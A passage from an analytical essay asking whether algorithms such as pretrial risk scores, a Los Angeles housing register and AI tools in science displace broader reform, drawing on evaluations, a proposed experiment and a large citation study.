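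If support for rent reform was lower in the algorithm group than in the problem-only group, the algorithm would have displaced some support. The caseworker group would test whether this effect was specific to algorithms. If extra caseworkers reduced support just as much, the danger the critics identified would apply to any modest success, and it would be odd to blame computer scientists in particular. The bus model would test whether news of a clever algorithm makes people less concerned about social problems in general.

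Half of each group could choose what the council should adopt, and half could rate the reform by itself, because this difference in the question may explain why the American and Australian results differ. Researchers could also offer to send each resident's opinion to the council. They could ask residents again three months later, since none of the survey experiments on nudges followed people long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

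The experiment would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. That is 7,800 people for five groups, or twice that if only half of each group answers each kind of question. Detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, as large as the one in the first carbon tax experiment, would take only about 170 people per group. Whether a policy keeps majority support depends on where support starts as well as how far it falls. The carbon tax kept its majority when support fell from 70% to 55%, lost it when support fell from 61% to 43%, and never had one in the experiment where support fell from 45% to 26%.

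Even this experiment would measure only what residents want. Researchers could test whether algorithms change what councils do if a foundation that couldn't afford to give every interested city a model chose the recipients by lottery. They could then compare budgets, agendas and votes in cities with and without a model. Suppose 40% of the cities without a model passed a rent reform, and having a model lowered the figure to 25%. Researchers would need about 150 cities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

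## What happened in courts, housing programmes and science

No one has yet run an experiment on whole councils, so the best evidence about governments comes from places that adopted an algorithm while considering a larger reform. American bail policy is especially useful because states have combined risk scores with bail reform in different ways.

Under money bail, a judge sets a sum that an accused person must pay to wait for trial at home. People who can't pay stay in jail, even if they are unlikely to flee or hurt anyone. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that the accused will miss a court date or face new charges. Many reformers hoped that scores would lead judges to release more people. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) imagines a county that makes a score the centrepiece of its reform for this reason. It also warns that a score can hold reform back, because it is based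 on records made under the old system. If 20% of a group used to miss court and text-message reminders lower this to 12%, the old score will still put the risk at 20%, and judges may jail people because of risk that the reminders have removed.

### New Jersey's score and its new law

On one day in October 2012, 1,547 people, or 12% of those in New Jersey's jails, were there because they couldn't pay bail of $2,500 or less. According to New Jersey Courts, the study that produced this count was one of the main catalysts for reform. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed New Jersey's risk score, recalls that the state's chief justice set up a committee on bail. Data analysis therefore helped the reform by diagnosing the problem, years before judges had a score. Abebe and colleagues describe diagnosis as one of the roles for computing.

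In January 2017 the state changed five things at once. It almost ended money bail, gave judges the score, and let them hold some defendants without bail. It also began monitoring people awaiting trial at home, and set time limits for prosecutions. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a higher risk of violence.

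New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants* gives the number of people in jail awaiting trial:

| Date | People in jail awaiting trial |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 9,235 |
| End of 2016, just before the law took effect | 7,271 |
| June 2019 | 4,997 |
| June 2020 | 4,625 |
| June 2025 | 6,661 |

The number fell by 4,238 between the end of 2015 and June 2019, but 46% of that fall came before the law took effect. Some counties had tested parts of the reform in late 2016, and judges were already training for it, so the reform may have caused some of the early fall. But measuring from 2015 attributes the entire fall to the reform.

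Anderson, Redcross and colleagues at the research organisation MDRC, with funding from Arnold Ventures, used a better method in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019). They forecast what would have happened without the reform, using records from January 2009 to June 2016. They forecast that 1,804 people arrested in July 2017 would spend at least ten days in jail. The actual number was 1,150, or 36% fewer, partly because police made fewer arrests for minor offences. Total arrests that month were about 12% below the forecast.

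The evaluation covers the five changes together, so it can't show what the score contributed. Nearly abolishing money bail had an obvious effect of its own. Judges set bail as a first condition of release only three times in 2017, and Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working in NJ?* reports that courts ordered only 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants to post bail in 2018, 90 of them after they had broken the conditions of their release. The number of people jailed also depends on the threshold officials set for the score. At first, the attorney general's guidelines let police seek a warrant, which meant a stay in jail, if someone scored 4 or more. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered the threshold to 3, so the same scoring system could send more people to jail.

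The score might plausibly still have helped the law pass by reassuring politicians who were nervous about giving up money bail, but the evaluation didn't study the politics. At least the score did not prevent the larger reform, since New Jersey adopted both.

The score works by the technical standard. Among people released in 2023, 10.9% of those with the lowest score for new crime faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest. But the jails still filled up again during the pandemic, when courts suspended trials and cases took longer. The package has not ended racial disparity either. Black people are about 15% of the state's population but made up 54% of the jail population in 2012, 60% in 2021 and 56% in 2024.

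### Advice and rules in Kentucky

Evidence from Kentucky comes closer to isolating the effect of a risk score, because less of the rest of the system changed. A 2011 law made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but released only slightly more people. These changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences also rose.

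Kentucky also had a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme reduced the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. The share of arrested people who missed a court appearance rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

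The two studies cover different people, so comparing their results is not a fair test of a score against a rule. But they suggest why the score's effect faded. Judges could look at the score and still decide as they always had, whereas the automatic programme made the decision for them. On this evidence, the score brought about little reform in Kentucky. It would have displaced other reform only if legislators would otherwise have passed a stronger law in 2011.

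Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, shows how people can wrongly credit a score for decisions made without it. In 2014 the county replaced an older score with the Public Safety Assessment and changed its policies. It then used money bail less and released more people, with no sign of a rise in missed court dates or new charges. But MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* for the county found that most of the changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the score, so judges' use of the score could explain at most a small part of the improvement.

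### A campaign group changes its mind

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American campaign group, spent years urging courts to adopt risk scores and give up money bail, but it withdrew its support for scores in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) gave two main reasons. The first was that the data reflect racism in policing and the courts, so using them deepens the inequity. The second was that scores had not delivered what the group expected. Some places that followed its advice released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The group now thought that where reform had worked, success "hasn't hinged on an assessment tool" but on officials' commitment to jailing fewer people.

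The group's statement comes close to admitting that scores displaced other goals. The group acknowledged that it had heard objections from civil rights organisations about three years earlier and had been too focused on fighting money bail to listen. But it had never treated scores as a substitute for ending money bail, since it planned to do both. It may have neglected other measures that it now recommends, such as giving people citations instead of arresting them, or helping them with transport and treatment. It didn't say how much money or effort those measures lost.

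Other experts drew the opposite conclusion. In the same month, NAPSA (2020), the association of agencies that supervise people awaiting trial, recommended banning money bail and adopting scores. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defended the scores on empirical grounds. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) is more cautious. It finds no sign that scores make the public less safe, but says it is unclear whether they usually lead to large, lasting reductions in jailing, and that several other effective reforms don't need scores. The results from Kentucky and Mecklenburg County fit this reading best.

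### California's Proposition 25

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law that would have abolished cash bail and used risk assessments to advise judges, who would have made the final decision. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) reports that the law went to a referendum before it could take effect. According to LAist, courts would have released people with a low score and held those with a high score, who could have argued for release before a judge. Local rules would have determined what happened to people with scores in between.

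The bail industry opposed the law as a threat to its business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California and the state's branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wanted to end cash bail but opposed the law because of the scores. Progressives agreed that cash bail was unjust but disagreed about whether its replacement would be even more racist, according to Mother Jones' *California Votes to Keep Cash Bail*. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020.

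Here the score may well have harmed the reform, because some of the reform's natural allies opposed it over the score. Critics of technical fixes usually describe a different harm, in which people decide that a problem no longer matters because an algorithm has dealt with it. Nobody decided that about bail. The law needed about six more votes in every hundred to survive, and the result doesn't show whether a version without scores would have won them. Some voters who disliked cash bail might have been even less willing to abolish it with nothing in its place. A poll could have tested this by asking half its respondents about ending bail with scores and half about ending it without them.

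The vote left in place the scores that parts of California were already using. Bail reform also continued, and in March 2021 the state's supreme court ruled that judges may not make a person's freedom depend solely on whether they can afford bail.

### Illinois without cash bail

Illinois took the route that California's civil rights groups had wanted. Its legislature passed the Pretrial Fairness Act in January 2021, and in September 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail completely. Miller (2026) explains in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that prosecutors now have to ask a judge to detain someone, and the judge has to apply a three-part test and consider the facts of the case.

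The reform didn't depend on risk scores, but courts still use them. Illinois law lets judges consult a score, though they can't deny release on that basis alone. A year after the change, someone involved told CBS News they were hearing "a lot more about the risk assessment" in court. A court-watching report by the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), a group that supports the law, still lists an Arnold Ventures tool in its glossary. The more obvious change was that hearings got longer. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the average went from about 4 minutes to 16.

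The results were smaller than either side had predicted. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first year jail populations fell by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 they had rebounded considerably, although the statewide total was still lower than before the law. Olson told Capitol News Illinois (*A year after end of cash bail*) that the share of people released had probably not changed dramatically, but that people now went home in a day or two without paying, instead of waiting several days while they found the money.

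In Cook County in 2025, judges detained people in about 64% of the cases where prosecutors asked them to. The score has a much more central role in New Jersey, where judges granted about 62% of the detention requests they decided in the first half of that year. These similar rates don't show that the score makes no difference, because prosecutors in the two states may be asking judges to detain different kinds of people.

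By 2026 the argument in Illinois was about crime and fairness rather than algorithms. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that pretrial jailing is still below its 2023 level. Tabor and Kapoor, who write for a group critical of the law, point to a rise in new charges in Cook County while crime was falling nationally in *Three things to know three years later* (2026). O'Connor's *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* (2026) finds that racial and economic disparities persist, especially among people charged with possessing a gun.

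Both states have kept their systems. The New Jersey Judiciary still defends the score as a help to judges in its 2026–27 budget submission. The greater threat to both reforms now comes from the federal government. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to list the places that had largely ended cash bail and to identify federal money that the government could withhold from them.

### The Los Angeles housing register

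Housing more people requires homes, whereas courts can release more people without building anything. This is why Virginia Eubanks objected to the Los Angeles housing register. When she studied it, outreach workers asked homeless people about things like illness, violence and drug use, and turned the answers into a score from 1 to 17. People with high scores had priority for permanent housing with support, and those with middling scores might get a temporary rent subsidy.

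Eubanks accepted that the register helped some people find homes. But many others handed over intimate information and got nothing in return, and the police could obtain some of it without a warrant. She also thought that ranking people hides the shortage of homes. If a city has 10 homes for 100 people, 90 will go without, however well it ranks them. Ranking makes it seem that each of the 90 missed out because they were not vulnerable enough, when the real reason is that there were only 10 homes.

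In November 2016 the city's voters approved $1.2 billion of borrowing, mostly for supportive housing, and in March 2017 the county's voters approved a sales tax that officials expected to raise about $355 million a year for homeless services. These votes are some evidence that the ranking didn't hide the shortage from voters too. The register can't have crowded out all support for new spending, though voters might have approved even more without it.

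The register could plausibly have helped. The mayor's homelessness strategy drew on it, as Abebe and colleagues note, and a list of people who qualify for a home but can't get one is a powerful argument for building more. But Los Angeles already counted its homeless population regularly, and residents could see the tents. Voters in Santa Clara and Alameda counties, near San Francisco, also approved large housing bonds in November 2016, which suggests that rising rents across California were an important reason.

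Those counties are an imperfect comparison because the federal government was pressing every area that received its homelessness grants to adopt a similar system. A better study would compare places that set up registers early with similar places that set them up late, and check whether housing budgets rose sooner in the first group. It would also check whether campaign leaflets and council speeches relied on figures that only the register could supply. If they did, the register probably made some difference.

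### AI and the range of scientific topics

The largest study of whether AI narrows what people work on is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026). It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier. But as a group, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

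The researchers found these papers by training a language model to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Human experts checked a sample and mostly agreed with its classifications. The model would miss any use of AI not mentioned in the title or abstract.

To measure the range of topics, a second model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers at random from a field, found the average position, c, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

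knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper and c

They did this 1,000 times for papers that used AI and 1,000 times for papers that didn't. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. This measure is closer to a radius than a count, so the result doesn't mean that 4.63% of topics disappeared, although the abstract describes it as a shrinking "volume of scientific topics".

The measure also depends heavily on the paper farthest from the average. Suppose five papers lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. Their average is 4, so the extent is 10. If the last paper were at 9, the average would be 3 and the extent only 6, although the other four papers hadn't moved. Repeated sampling makes a fluke unlikely, and AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which uses the spread of all the papers. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

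The abstract also states that AI reduces scientists' "engagement with one another" by 22%. This figure is about citations rather than conversations or joint work. If n papers cite the same earlier paper, and k pairs of them also cite each other, then:

engagement = k / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five papers form ten pairs, so if citations link two of them, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research. Hao and colleagues think this means that many researchers gather around a few popular results without building on one another's work. However, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover about a 3.5% wider range of topics than those that cite a paper without AI.

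They attribute the narrowing to the supply of data. Researchers used more AI on topics with more available data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost nothing to do with how much they used. This makes sense because most of these methods learn from examples. A biologist with 100,000 labelled images of skin cancer can train a model, while someone studying how life began has much less to train one on. If the biologist then gets more citations and an earlier promotion, younger scientists have a reason to choose subjects like skin cancer.

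But the study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science before and after AI. Imagine a field with 1,000 papers on 50 topics. If ten more papers appear, all using AI and all on the same five topics, the AI papers are much narrower than the rest, yet nobody has abandoned the other 45 topics. AI has displaced work on those 45 only if some scientists would otherwise have studied them. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but scientists who adopt AI may also differ in ambition, funding or equipment.

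A stronger test would compare the later topics of scientists who suddenly gained access to an AI tool with those of similar scientists who didn't. Researchers would also have to track grants to learn whether money shifted as well as attention. The finding that funders' priorities don't predict where scientists use AI can't show whether funders later moved money towards the subjects where scientists used it.

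These results also cannot be applied directly to social policy. The study left out economics, political science and sociology, and a scientist choosing a subject is in a different position from a council choosing between a list and a rent reform, because councils answer to voters and can often adopt both. One part of the explanation could still carry over. Housing offices have far more records about tenants than about how a new rent law would work, so an analyst who chooses subjects by how much data is available will study tenants.

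Most of the AI in the study was also fairly old. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort examples into categories. The analysis of recent language models was preliminary and ended in March 2025. Hao and colleagues suggest that newer systems could widen science if developers built them to run experiments and collect new kinds of data, instead of only analysing the data scientists already have.
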